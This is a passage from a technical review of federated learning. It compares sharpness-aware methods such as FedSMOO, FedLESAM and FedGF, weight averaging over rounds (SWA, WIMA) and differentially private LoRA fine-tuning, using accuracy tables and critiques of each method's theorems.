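2. Compute the gradient g̃ at that point and mix again, u = (1 − γ)h + γg̃.
3. Update wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηu.

The server bases the global update on the average of the directions u over clients and local steps. In the example with slopes 3 and −1, suppose h equals the true global slope, 1. B's mixed direction is then 1 − 2γ, so B correctly steps right if γ is below one half. Unlike MoFedSAM, FedVSSAM uses the shared direction in both the uphill step and the descent step. Xiao and colleagues argue that correcting only one stage leaves the others misaligned, because the uphill step determines where the client computes the gradient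 that the server averages.

### FedSMOO

The earliest of the six methods doesn't use the global model's movement at all. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Regularized Sharpness Aware Minimization in Federated Learning*, start from the requirement that all clients' perturbations sᵢ equal one shared perturbation s. FedSMOO enforces this gradually, with a correction vector μᵢ that each client keeps between rounds. The server sends out w and s, and for each batch the client does the following:

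1. Compute the gradient g at wᵢ and set sᵢ = ρ·(g − μᵢ − s)/‖g − μᵢ − s‖.
2. Update the correction: μᵢ ← μᵢ + (sᵢ − s).
3. Compute a second gradient at wᵢ + sᵢ.
4. Use that gradient in the same regularised local step as FedGloSS.

Each client returns its model wᵢ and the vector μᵢ − sᵢ. The server averages these vectors and rescales the result to length ρ to get the next s. It also averages the models and adjusts the result with its own copy of the regulariser.

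Step 1 subtracts s even though the method is meant to make clients follow s, but the correction compensates. If every client's perturbation has settled at s, then g − μᵢ − s is a positive multiple of s for each client. By the server's rule, the average of μᵢ minus s is also a positive multiple of s. Averaging the first expression over clients and adding the second shows that s points along the clients' average gradient, the direction that SAM on the global loss requires.

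The clients can take a while to start stepping in the same direction. Suppose client B has slope −1 and μ_B = 0, and s already points right with length 0.05. Each step left lowers B's correction by only 0.1, so B takes eleven uphill steps to the left before it turns right. How quickly the clients align therefore depends on the size of their gradients relative to ρ. A client that rarely takes part also resumes with an old correction.

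### Costs and staleness

The table gives the number of model-sized vectors per client per round. The last column assumes that 10 of 100 clients take part in each round, so each client takes part once every ten rounds on average.

| Method | Gradients per local step | Vectors down / up | Stored on the client | Age of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 1 | 1 / 1 | nothing | none needed |
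| FedSAM | 2 | 1 / 1 | nothing | current, but local |
| FedSMOO | 2 | 2 / 2 | μᵢ and vᵢ | one round for s, about ten for μᵢ |
| FedGF | 2 | 2 / 1 | nothing | one round |
| FedLESAM | 1 | 1 / 1 | last global model received | about ten rounds |
| FedGloSS | 1, or 2 with SAM clients | 1 / 1 | vᵢ | one round |
| FedNSAM | 1 | 1 or 2 / 1 | nothing | a fading average of all rounds |
| FedVSSAM | 2 | 2 / 1 | nothing | past rounds, mixed with a current gradient |

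Liu and colleagues report that FedNSAM needs the same amount of communication as FedAvg, although its clients use both w and m. This is possible because the shift is constant within a round, so the server can send a single shifted model, as in FedGloSS.

An older estimate isn't always worse. The global model's last update reflects only the clients in the last round, whereas the difference that a FedLESAM client uses spans about ten rounds and therefore about a hundred client updates. When Fan and colleagues sampled 10 of 200 clients per round instead of 10 of 100, the average wait between a client's turns doubled to twenty rounds. FedLESAM's average lead over FedSAM grew from 0.8 to 1.3 points, though each client also had half as much data.

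The extra gradient affects training time. To reach 74% on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet α of 0.1, FedAvg needed 786 rounds and 88 minutes of computation. FedSMOO needed 29% of FedAvg's rounds and about 55 minutes. FedLESAM-D, which adds FedDyn's regulariser to FedLESAM, needed 31% of FedAvg's rounds but only about 26 minutes. It sent about 60% as much data as FedAvg in total, which implies roughly twice as much per round, so the one-vector figure in the table holds only for plain FedLESAM.

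### Accuracy in the main experiments

The table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-100 from five of the papers. The first two rows and the last are for ResNet-18, and the other two are for a small convolutional network.

| Method | α | Clients per round | FedSAM | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedSMOO | 0.1 | 10 of 100 | 43.4% | 46.5% |
| FedLESAM | 0.1 | 10 of 100 | 43.4% | 44.5% |
| FedGF | 0 | 5 of 100 | 29.4% | 45.4% |
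| FedGloSS with SAM clients | 0 | 5 of 100 | 28.7% | 50.6% |
| FedNSAM | 0.1 | 10 of 100 | 40.2% | 58.5% |

For FedVSSAM, Xiao and colleagues likewise report higher accuracy than earlier SAM-based methods across a range of settings.

The methods with the largest gains change much more than the perturbation. FedNSAM's gain of 18 points includes the effect of momentum, FedGF's 16 points include the effect of reduced drift at c = 1, and FedGloSS's 22 points include the effect of the regulariser. FedLESAM, which changes only the perturbation, gained one point.

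The advantages also depend on how much the clients' data differ. On CIFAR-100, FedGF's lead over FedSAM shrank from 16 points with one class per client to 4 at the intermediate setting and 0.1 on nearly homogeneous data. A likely reason is that when clients are alike, FedSAM's uphill steps already point roughly uphill on the global loss. With 20 clients per round at the intermediate setting, FedGF scored 46.1%, below FedSMOO's 47.5%. FedGF's advantage was greatest with a larger network (ResNet-18), one class per client and only 5 clients per round, where it reached 42.9%, compared with 22.3% for FedSMOO and 16.0% for FedSAM.

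FedSMOO scored low there because Lee and Yoon ran it without its regulariser, to compare the perturbations alone. With the small network and one class per client, this version reached 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 35.4% on CIFAR-100. Caldarola and colleagues ran the complete method with nearly the same set-up and got 81.3% and 47.8%. FedSAM scored about the same in both studies, so the regulariser probably adds about 12 points, far more than the perturbation correction does.

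Each of these comparisons comes from a group introducing its own method. Fan and colleagues adopted FedSMOO's experimental settings and most likely copied the figures for FedAvg, FedDyn and FedSMOO from the original paper, since the two sets match to the second decimal. The agreement between the two papers is therefore no evidence that FedSMOO's results replicate. The runs by Caldarola and colleagues are better evidence, because in them FedSMOO came a clear second to a rival method and well ahead of FedSAM.

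### How much does the perturbation add?

Some of the experiments come close to changing only the perturbation. The best known is FedSMOO's ablation, which added one component at a time on CIFAR-10, with three classes per client and 10 of 100 clients per round. In Sun and Tao's summary, accuracy rose from 74.08% to 77.63% with the regulariser, to 80.13% with client SAM and to 81.58% with the perturbation correction. The correction added 1.45 points, the smallest of the three gains.

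Other papers contain comparisons that isolate the perturbation almost as well:

| What changes | Data | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedSMOO's correction, added to FedDyn with SAM clients | CIFAR-10, α = 0 | 79.3% | 81.3% | 2.0 |
| FedSMOO's correction, added to FedSAM | CIFAR-10, α = 0 | 68.1% | 68.8% | 0.7 |
| FedSMOO's correction, added to FedSAM | CIFAR-100, α = 0 | 29.4% | 35.4% | 5.9 |
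| FedLESAM's perturbation in place of FedSAM's | CIFAR-10, three classes per client | 75.5% | 77.3% | 1.8 |
| Server SAM, added to FedDyn | CIFAR-10, α = 0 | 65.5% | 69.5% | 4.0 |
| Server SAM, added to FedDyn with SAM clients | CIFAR-10, α = 0 | 79.3% | 83.9% | 4.6 |

The first row and the last two come from Caldarola and colleagues, the second and third from Lee and Yoon, and the fourth from Fan and colleagues. Small differences may not be reliable. FedDyn with SAM clients, for instance, had a spread of 3.1 points, more than the gain in the first row. Across the 16 settings that Fan and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, FedLESAM beat FedSAM 15 times, by 1.1 points on average and with half the gradient computations. Aiming the perturbation at the global loss thus seems to help fairly consistently, usually by one to five points.

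The estimated perturbation may help more when the base method already limits drift. On CIFAR-10, it added an average of 1.7 points to FedAvg, 3.8 to SCAFFOLD and 3.1 to FedDyn. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 1.8, 3.8 and 3.7 points. With less drift, the global model's path follows the global gradient more closely and gives a better estimate of the uphill direction.

### Sharpness on the client's data and on all data

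Better accuracy alone doesn't show that these methods flatten the global loss. For a more direct test, Caldarola and colleagues measured client models under the other methods, as they had for FedAvg. The table gives the average λ_max over the same five one-class clients on CIFAR-100.

| Method | λ_max on the client's own data | λ_max on all data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 220 | 253 |
| FedSAM | 5 | 171 |
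| FedSMOO | 278 | 77 |
| FedGloSS | 234 | 34 |

FedSAM made its clients' models extremely flat on their own data, but only a third flatter than FedAvg's on all clients' data. With FedSMOO and FedGloSS, client models were as sharp as FedAvg's on their own data but much flatter on all clients' data, as expected of methods that target the global loss. The global model's λ_max on CIFAR-10 at α = 0 was 2.0 with FedGloSS and 15.4 with FedSMOO.

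In the matching CIFAR-10 results for client models, most of the flattening came from combining the regulariser with ordinary client SAM. Average λ_max, measured on all data, was 319 with FedDyn, 12 with FedDyn and SAM clients, and 4 with FedGloSS, whose server SAM flattened the loss somewhat further. FedSMOO, which adds its perturbation correction to FedDyn and SAM clients, averaged 28. The correction was associated with higher accuracy as well as higher λ_max in this comparison, so it may not work by making the loss flatter.

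Lee and Yoon found a similar mismatch with their own measure, flatness discrepancy. On CIFAR-100 with one class per client, FedGF and MoFedSAM both had a discrepancy of 0.13, but FedGF was 16 points more accurate.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Most of these methods come with a convergence theorem, which typically states that the average size of the gradient of the ordinary loss goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. This doesn't show that the method finds a flat minimum, because the gradient is zero at the minimum of the sharp parabola 50w² as well as at the minimum of the flat one.

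For FedSMOO, the bound on the average squared gradient has one term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T and another proportional to ρ². The second term also vanishes because the theorem lets the radius ρ shrink in proportion to 1/√T. Sun and Tao point out that a guarantee for the worst-case loss at a fixed radius would need a separate argument. The theorem also assumes that clients solve their local problems exactly, but in practice they take a limited number of gradient steps.

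As the radius shrinks, so does the rise in loss that SAM is meant to control. At a minimum with λ_max = 100, a weight change of length 1/√T can raise the loss by about 0.06 when T is 800, but only by about 0.0006 when T is 80,000. In the limit, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss. The experiments, however, use a fixed radius, such as 0.1 for FedSMOO.

The same issue affects FedGF's theorem on flatness discrepancy. Lee and Yoon prove that an upper bound on the discrepancy goes to zero over training, but they let ρ shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, and any smooth model has almost no sharpness within a tiny radius. Their bound on the gradient goes to zero only if all clients take part; otherwise, a heterogeneity term remains however long training runs, even at c = 1. They also found that the original FedSAM proof had mistakenly omitted such a term. FedNSAM's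 theorem covers partial participation, again with ρ equal to 1/√T, and bounds the gradient at the look-ahead point.

Fan and colleagues keep ρ fixed. With full participation, their bounds for FedSAM and FedLESAM differ only by an extra term in FedSAM's. That term shrinks at least as fast as 1/T, while the largest shared terms shrink only as 1/√T, so FedLESAM's theoretical advantage fades as training continues. FedLESAM's bound also fails in a simple case that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, with a single client, exact gradients and the loss ½w². The bound implies that the gradient at the global model goes to zero, but FedLESAM settles at w = −ρ, where the gradient is −ρ. The gradient does go to zero at the perturbed weight, so a bound on the gradient there might still hold.

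## What does averaging global models over many rounds do?

Averaging the global models from many rounds mostly cancels the swings caused by having only a few clients in each round. It adds no work for the clients, and it has raised FedAvg's accuracy more than client SAM has when clients differ greatly. The idea comes from centralised training, where its inventors attributed the gain to flatness, but in federated learning the evidence points more to the cancelling of these swings.

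### Stochastic weight averaging

FedAvg averages the models of different clients within one round. Stochastic weight averaging, or SWA, averages models from different moments of one training run. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, proposed it for centralised training:

1. Train normally for the whole usual budget, or for about 75% of it.
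2. Keep training with a learning rate that stays high, or that falls during each cycle and then jumps back up.
3. After each pass over the data, or at the end of each cycle, add the current weights w to a running average of the n models collected so far: w_avg ← (n·w_avg + w)/(n + 1).
4. Use w_avg as the final model. Training itself always continues from w.

With a high learning rate, gradient noise keeps the model moving around the minimum. Izmailov and colleagues treat its positions as random draws from a bell-shaped cloud centred on the minimum. In many dimensions, almost all of such a cloud lies in a thin shell around the centre. If each of 10,000 weights is off by a random amount with standard deviation 0.01, the model is about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1 from the centre, and nearly every draw is between 0.98 and 1.02 from it. Averaging 25 independent draws divides the typical error in each weight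 by 5, so the average is about 0.2 from the centre, which is closer than training alone would almost ever get.

On CIFAR-100, a 164-layer network trained with SWA had a test error 1.5 points lower than one trained ordinarily, although its training loss was slightly higher. Izmailov and colleagues moved away from both solutions in ten random directions, and had to go much further from the SWA solution to raise the error by the same amount. Moving in random directions reveals little about λ_max, though. Izmailov and colleagues argue that the training and test surfaces are slightly shifted relative to each other, so a central point is safer than one at the edge.

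Networks with batch normalisation need one more pass over the data to recompute the layers' statistics for the averaged weights. A federated server has no data, so the clients would have to run this pass.

### A global model that swings between rounds

In federated learning the global model also moves because different clients take part in each round. Suppose two equally weighted clients have the losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)², so the global loss has its minimum of 0.5 at w = 0. The clients take turns, one per round, and local training moves the model halfway to the current client's optimum. The global model ends up alternating between 1/3 and −1/3, where the global loss is 0.556. Averaging two successive models then gives w = 0, the global minimum.

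The curvature is 1 at all three points, so averaging lowers the loss here without moving to a flatter place. Sharpness at radius 0.05 still falls from 0.018 to 0.001, because the slope drops to zero.

If the server picks the client at random, the model varies between −1 and 1, and its loss is on average 0.167 above the minimum. Averaging 100 successive models gives a model whose loss is about 0.005 above the minimum, a 34-fold reduction. The reduction would be 100-fold if the models were independent, but each one starts from the one before.

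Averaging global models over many rounds can also reduce the curvature, but only if the loss curves less in the middle of the basin than around the edge. The same condition applies to averaging clients within a round.

### Averaging on the server

Caldarola and colleagues brought SWA to federated learning in 2022. After 75% of the rounds, the server starts keeping a second model, w_avg, which it never sends to clients. It updates w_avg every c rounds with the formula in step 3. The clients' learning rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 over each cycle of c rounds, then returns to 0.01. On CIFAR-100, c was 20, so the average included about 250 models from the last 5,000 of 20,000 rounds.

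An average that keeps every model since its start must start late, because early models are poor. A sliding window avoids this by dropping old ones. Caldarola, Caputo and Ciccone (2023), in *Window-based Model Averaging Improves Generalization in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, introduced this method as WIMA:

w̄ₜ = (1/W) · (wₜ + wₜ₋₁ + … + wₜ₋W₊₁)

Let w₀ be the model just before the window and Δ₁, …, Δ_W the pseudo-gradients of the rounds inside it. With plain FedAvg, the same average is

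w̄ = w₀ − Σⱼ ((W − j + 1)/W) · Δⱼ

The weight on each update falls from 1 for the oldest in the window to 1/W for the newest. With W = 100, the latest group of clients moves the averaged model by only 1% of its update. Caldarola and colleagues interpret the falling weights as a decaying server learning rate. The match isn't exact, because the clients computed their updates from the unaveraged models and would have computed different ones if the learning rate had fallen.

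Iterative moving averaging, from Zhou and colleagues, also averages over a window (P global models) and starts after about 75% of the rounds, but the server sends the average back to the clients as their next starting point. The earlier method in *Server Averaging for Federated Learning* does this only once every R rounds.

Sending the average back to the clients slows training. If local training moves the model by a fixed distance d each round, starting from the mean of the last P models cuts the speed to 2d/(P + 1) per round. With P = 9, that is a fifth of the original speed. The slowdown matters little near the end of training, when the model mostly oscillates and makes little progress.

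An exponential average needs no window:

w̄ₜ = β·w̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·wₜ

With β = 0.98, an exponential moving average smooths independent noise about as much as a window of 99 models, but the server stores only one extra model. If the server sends this average back every round, the clients start from w̄ₜ₋₁ and return w̄ₜ₋₁ − Δ on average, so the formula becomes w̄ₜ = w̄ₜ₋₁ − (1 − β)Δ. This is ordinary FedAvg with a server learning rate of 1 − β.

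In *FedEMA-Distill* (2026), the server broadcasts an exponential average of the global model. The method also has clients upload predictions on a small public dataset instead of weights, and the server trains the global model on those predictions.

In the table below, lag is the average age of the models in the average.

| Method | Extra models on the server | Lag in rounds | Do clients receive the average? |
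| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclic averaging from 75% | 1 | 2,500 at the end of 20,000 rounds | no |
| WIMA, W = 100 | about 100 | 49.5 | no |
| Iterative moving averaging | about P | (P − 1)/2 | every round |
| Server Averaging | about P | depends on which P models it uses | every R rounds |
| Exponential average, β = 0.98 | 1 | 49 | optional |

Memory is rarely an obstacle. A hundred copies of the 1.66-million-weight network of McMahan and colleagues take up 660 megabytes.

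### Where averaging raises accuracy

Caldarola and colleagues tested cyclic averaging on CIFAR-100, with 5, 10 or 20 of the 100 clients taking part in each round. Each cell gives FedAvg's test accuracy first without cyclic averaging, then with it.

| α | 5 clients | 10 clients | 20 clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30.25% → 39.34% | 36.74% → 39.74% | 38.59% → 39.85% |
| 0.5 | 40.43% → 43.90% | 41.27% → 44.02% | 42.17% → 42.09% |
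| 1000 | 49.92% → 50.98% | 50.25% → 50.87% | 50.66% → 50.92% |

The gain is nine points in the top left corner and almost nothing on the right or at the bottom. The statistics of sampling explain this pattern. If the clients' updates have variance v around their mean, then the average update of m clients drawn from N has variance

(v/m) · (N − m)/(N − 1)

With 100 clients, this is 0.19v for 5 participants, 0.04v for 20 and zero for all 100. The variance v is large when each client has a single class and small when all clients have nearly the same mix of classes. Averaging therefore has less noise to remove when more clients participate or when their data are more similar.

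With one class per client, averaging also made accuracy almost independent of the number of participants. Accuracy was between 39.3% and 39.9% at all three participation levels, and 5 clients with averaging did slightly better than 20 without. It was still about 11 points lower than in the homogeneous case. Averaging over rounds can make up for missing clients, but it does not stop clients from drifting during local training.

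Averaging matters much more than the cyclic learning rate. With one class per client and 5 clients per round, averaging with a constant learning rate gave 38.9%, while the cyclic rate without averaging gave 30.7%.

Starting to average too early reduced accuracy. In the same setting, starting at round 1,000 gave 24.5%, which is worse than FedAvg, while starting at rounds 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 gave 30.7%, 36.2% and 39.3%. At α = 1000 the starting round hardly mattered, and round 5,000 was slightly the best. Training on homogeneous data gets close to its final model much sooner, so including early models in the average lowers accuracy less.

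WIMA gave similar gains with a deeper network, ResNet-20, and 10 of 100 clients per round. On CIFAR-100, FedAvg's accuracy rose from 23.0% to 27.9% at α = 0 and from 31.2% to 34.5% at α = 0.5. SCAFFOLD's rose from 45.7% to 49.8% at α = 0, so averaging helps even when the training method already corrects for drift. On a set of landmark photographs divided by photographer, FedAvg gained almost five points. Gains were much smaller on handwriting (1.5 points) and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays (0.9 points).

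Caldarola and colleagues also compared WIMA with using more clients per round. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.05, FedAvg with WIMA and 10% of clients per round was at least as accurate as FedAvg alone with 20%. FedAvg with WIMA and 20% of clients was more accurate than FedAvg alone with 50%.

The best window length, W, was 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0, accuracy was 67.3% for W = 5, 69.1% for 10, 69.8% for 50, 69.9% for 100 and 68.7% for 200. With 10% of clients taking part each round, a window of 5 rounds includes on average 41% of the clients, one of 10 includes 65%, and one of 50 includes more than 99%. Windows longer than 50 rounds add older models but few new clients. CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern except at W = 50, where accuracy was 22.8%, compared with 25.7% at W = 10 and 27.9% at W = 100. The 22.8% is probably a misprint or the result of a failed run.

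### FedSWA and FedMoSWA

FedSWA takes its name from stochastic weight averaging, but in the reported experiments it doesn't average models over rounds. Liu and colleagues change FedAvg in two places:

1. During each client's K local steps, the learning rate falls in a straight line from η towards rη, with r = 0.1. It returns to η at the start of the next round.
2. The server averages the returned models to get v̄ and sets w ← w + η_s·(v̄ − w).

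The second step is an exponential moving average only when η_s is between 0 and 1. The paper describes it as one, but its experiments use η_s = 1.5. The new model is then 1.5v̄ − 0.5w, so the old model w has a negative weight. If w is 1 and v̄ is 0.8, the server moves to 0.7, past the clients' average. *FedExP* (2023) uses this kind of extrapolation to speed up FedAvg.

The improvement seems to come from the falling learning rate. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.6, accuracy fell steadily from 59.8% at r = 0.1 to 54.2% at r = 1, where the local rate stays constant, and FedAvg also reached 54.2%. Smaller steps at the end of local training leave less batch noise in the returned model and shorten the client's path. Over 50 steps the average learning rate is about 0.56η, and multiplying by 1.5 on the server brings the total movement back to roughly 84% of FedAvg's, if the gradients are similar.

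FedMoSWA adds a correction for client drift. Each client keeps a vector cᵢ, an estimate of its own average gradient, and the server keeps m, an estimate of the global one. The local step becomes

wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηₖ · (g − cᵢ + m)

where g is the batch gradient and ηₖ the current learning rate. After local training, the client sets cᵢ to the average gradient along its path, and the server updates

m ← m + γ · average of (cᵢ − m)

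with γ = 0.2. This is a genuine exponential average over rounds, but of gradients instead of models. SCAFFOLD corrects drift in a similar way, but gives equal weight to every client's stored vector, however old. With 10 of 100 clients per round, many of those vectors are ten or more rounds out of date. FedMoSWA gives more weight to recent ones. It sends two model-sized vectors in each direction, twice as much as FedAvg.

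These are the accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 10 of 100 clients per round:

| α | FedAvg | FedSWA | FedMoSWA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 45.8% | 50.3% | 61.9% |
| 0.3 | 52.5% | 55.5% | 66.2% |
| 0.6 | 54.2% | 59.8% | 67.9% |

Most of FedMoSWA's advantage comes from the drift correction. At α = 0.6, the correction alone reached 65.9%, and FedSWA's two changes added only 2.0 points. FedSWA was less accurate than MoFedSAM at all three values of α. The differences were smaller with a pretrained vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet at α = 0.1. FedAvg reached 70.9%, FedSWA 71.9% and FedMoSWA 73.8%.

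Liu and colleagues present both methods as a search for flat global minima and support this with loss plots. But their generalisation bound limits how much the trained model can change when one training example changes, and it contains no measure of the solution's curvature. The supporting lemma for FedSWA sets η_s to 1, so it does not cover the extrapolation used in the experiments.

### FedMut

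FedMut, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, spreads models around the current global model instead of collecting them over time. The server sends each participating client a copy of the global model, shifted by a scaled version of the last global update. The signs of the shifts vary between layers and copies so that the shifts largely cancel. The clients train these copies, and the server averages the results as usual.

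A model with one weight shows how this can favour flat regions. If two clients share the loss f and start at w + d and w − d, the average of their slopes is approximately

f′(w) + ½d²·f‴(w)

This is the slope of f + ½d²f″, the original loss plus a penalty on curvature. FedMut can therefore push the global model toward lower curvature without computing an uphill step. If the clients have different losses f_A and f_B, there is an additional term, ½d·(f_A″ − f_B″), which can easily be larger than the penalty when d is small. Random signs make this term cancel over many rounds, but within a round it acts as noise.

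### A flatter location or less noise?

Averaging over rounds could help because the average lies in a flatter part of the basin, or because it removes random movement from the latest clients and batches. In both explanations, the average is nearer the centre of the basin, but the centre is better in the first because it is flat and in the second only because the loss is lower there.

The federated results favour the explanation that averaging helps by reducing noise. In the 2022 experiments, FedAvg's λ_max was about as high at α = 1000 as at α = 0, so there was as much sharpness to remove. Yet averaging raised accuracy by one point at α = 1000 and nine at α = 0. FedSAM showed the opposite pattern, gaining four points at α = 1000 and less than one at α = 0. If both methods worked mainly by flattening the global model, they should have helped at the same values of α. Averaging also sometimes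 raised λ_max while improving accuracy. In centralised training of the same network, where every batch comes from the full mix of classes, SWA gained only half a point.

Experiments outside federated learning suggest the same. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested window and exponential averages on seven large tasks, including translation and speech recognition. Averaged models reached a target validation score in about 78% of the usual number of steps, but final scores improved only slightly. The averaged model closely tracked a run whose learning rate fell faster, which also suppresses noise. The best window was about 1% of training, the same proportion as WIMA's 100 of 10,000 rounds.

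Ajroldi and colleagues averaged weights while also lowering the learning rate, so little noise remained at the end of training. In the 2022 federated runs on CIFAR, the learning rate fell only within the short cycles. Lowering it steadily over the last quarter of training might therefore have produced part of their nine-point gain without averaging.

The best evidence that averaging moves the model to a flatter location comes from the original SWA experiments. Izmailov and colleagues found that the averaged model had a slightly higher training loss than the ordinary model but a lower test error. Cancelling noise should have lowered both. The ordinary model had also finished training with a low learning rate, so it had little noise left to cancel.

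An experiment to separate the explanations could take two models from one noisy run at α = 0 with 5 clients per round, the last global model and the average over many rounds. Both would then train briefly with all 100 clients and a small, falling learning rate until their global training losses were equal. Removing all the noise from training would not separate the explanations, because with every client taking part and full-data gradients, successive models would hardly differ near the end, and averaging them would have almost no effect under either explanation.

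Training both the last global model and the average a little further, then comparing them at equal training loss, could help explain the average's higher test accuracy. If averaging only cancels noise, the last global model should reach the same test accuracy as the average. If the average lies in a better part of the basin, it should remain more accurate. Measuring λ_max and the Hessian trace on all clients' data at that point would show whether the better part is also flatter. The extra training must be short, since a long run could bring both models to the same point and hide a real difference.

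## Can filtering noisy updates flatten the global model?

Filtering noisy updates came with a flatter global model and much higher accuracy in the one paper that measured both. Other results in that paper suggest that reduced noise wasn't the main reason, and its flatness figures depend on how the model splits its weights between two matrices. Clients or the server add the noise to protect privacy, so that nobody can tell what any one person's data contributed.

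### Clipping and noise

The usual standard of protection is differential privacy. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set U of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ U] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ U] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, one example can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Client-level privacy applies the same formula to datasets that differ in all of one client's data.

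Training meets this standard in two steps. The first is clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold C:

g ← g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

The second step adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the summed gradients. Clipping limits how far one example can shift the sum, and the noise hides shifts of that size. For client-level privacy, the same steps apply to whole client updates.

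Clipping and noise both harm training. With C = 1, clipping shortens the gradient (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8) but leaves (0.3, 0.4) unchanged, so the first goes from ten times as long as the second to only twice as long. The noise vector gets longer as the model grows, because every weight receives some noise. In *Make Landscape Flatter in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 with σ = 0.95, C = 0.2 and 50 clients per round. The noise in the average update then has a standard deviation of σC/50 = 0.0038 per weight. Across about 11 million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 12.6, while the average update itself can't be longer than 0.2.

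Flatness should make such noise less harmful. Near a minimum, independent noise with variance v in every weight raises the loss on average by ½v times the Hessian trace, so the trace matters more here than λ_max.

It is less clear whether the noise also makes a model sharper. Shi and colleagues plotted the loss surfaces of FedAvg and its private version, DP-FedAvg, on CIFAR-10, and the private model's surface looked steeper. An extended version of their paper, *Towards the Flatter Landscape and Better Generalization in Federated Learning* (2023), attributes the private model's poorer generalisation to clipping, and its sensitivity to weight changes to greater disagreement between clients. But the private model also had a higher loss, and under cross-entropy a less confident model that has not finished training often has more curvature. Ordinary gradient noise also tends to push a model toward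 flatter regions, as the work on local SGD found.

### Low-rank adapters

Training fewer numbers is one way to reduce the total noise. LoRA, the low-rank method from the first section, does this by training only the two thin factors B and A:

W = W₀ + sBA

The frozen matrix W₀ has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and r = 16, B and A together hold 32,768 numbers, compared with about a million in the full matrix. With the same amount of noise on each number, the noise vector is 5.7 times shorter. B starts at zero and A at random values, so training begins at the pretrained model.

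In federated fine-tuning, the server usually averages the clients' B matrices and A matrices separately, which differs from averaging the products BA. Suppose one client returns (B, A) = (1, 1) and another returns (−1, −1). Both products are 1, so the two clients have the same model. The averaged factors are (0, 0), with product 0, and the correction has vanished. For equally weighted clients the error is

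mean of BᵢAᵢ − B̄Ā = mean of (Bᵢ − B̄)(Aᵢ − Ā)

where B̄ and Ā are the averaged factors. Opposite signs are an extreme case, since all clients start a round from the same factors. If they start at (1, 1) and end at (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9), the mean product is 1.01 and the product of the means is 1. Doubling the distance between the clients would quadruple this error.

A bad average of this kind need not be sharp. If both clients have the loss ½(BA − 1)², λ_max is 2 at the minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At their average, (0, 0), the loss is 0.5 but λ_max is only 1, and the loss curves downward in another direction.

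### LA-LoRA

In the LoRA paper from the first section, Liu and colleagues nevertheless attribute the global model's sharpness to this averaging. They present loss plots and λ_max values for global models, but without matching values for the clients' models before averaging, these can't show how much of the sharpness averaging caused.

Their remedy, LA-LoRA, changes how clients train:

1. On odd-numbered local steps, the client computes a gradient for B on each example in the batch, clips these gradients, adds them up with noise and divides by the batch size.
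2. An optional filter smooths the noisy gradient, and the client uses the result to update B while A stays fixed.
3. On even-numbered steps, the client does the same for A while B stays fixed.
4. After 20 steps the client returns both factors, and the server averages each separately.

One reason for alternating is that each factor's gradient depends on the other factor:

∇_A L = sBᵀ∇_W L,  ∇_B L = s∇_W L Aᵀ

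If A and B are updated at the same time, each update is computed from a value of the other matrix that is about to change. Liu and colleagues call this gradient coupling and track it by the cosine between the two gradients. Under private federated training, the cosine was 0.34 with simultaneous updates and 0.45 with alternating ones. However, A and B contain different weights, so the cosine depends on how one pairs their entries and is only an indirect measure of interference.

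The other reason is noise. Adding noise N_B and N_A to the factors gives

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + BN_A + N_BA + N_BN_A

If each noise entry has standard deviation τ, the entries of N_BN_A have standard deviation τ²√r. This term alone is larger than the noise from perturbing W directly when τ is above 1/√r, which is 0.25 for r = 16. A simulation by Liu and colleagues showed the same crossover, with LoRA less noisy than full training at small noise levels and noisier at large ones.

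Alternating removes N_BN_A from any single step, but the term returns over the training run because the noise from one step stays in B, the next step adds noise to A, and their product contains N_BN_A again. Alternating does reduce the number of noisy updates each factor receives per round from twenty to ten, and A's gradient is computed using the latest B. On CIFAR-100, it also cut the time per round from 30 to 17 seconds and halved memory use.

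The main experiments fine-tuned Swin-B, a pretrained vision transformer with 88 million weights. Eight clients had strongly skewed data, and four of them took part in each of 100 rounds. At ε = 3, test accuracies were as follows, with DP-LoRA standing for ordinary private LoRA:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DP-LoRA | 56.52% | 30.64% |
| DP-LoRA with the filter | 69.08% | 49.85% |
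| Alternation without the filter | 70.38% | 53.07% |
| LA-LoRA (both) | 75.29% | 61.97% |

Two rival methods avoid the averaging error. FFA-LoRA never trains A, and RoLoRA trains only B in one round and only A in the next. All clients in a round therefore share one factor, so averaging the other gives the exact average product. On Tiny ImageNet, FFA-LoRA reached 39.8% and RoLoRA reached 44.2%. Alternation without the filter reached 53.1% despite still having the error, so averaging the factors separately is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

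How much alternating helps depends on a combination of conditions. These results are for Swin-T, a smaller version of the network, on CIFAR-100 without the filter. The private runs use ε = 3.

| Training | Both factors at once | Alternating | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federated, not private | 90.56% | 91.25% | 0.7 |
| Centralised, private | 76.11% | 77.29% | 1.2 |
| Federated, private | 45.40% | 56.62% | 11.2 |

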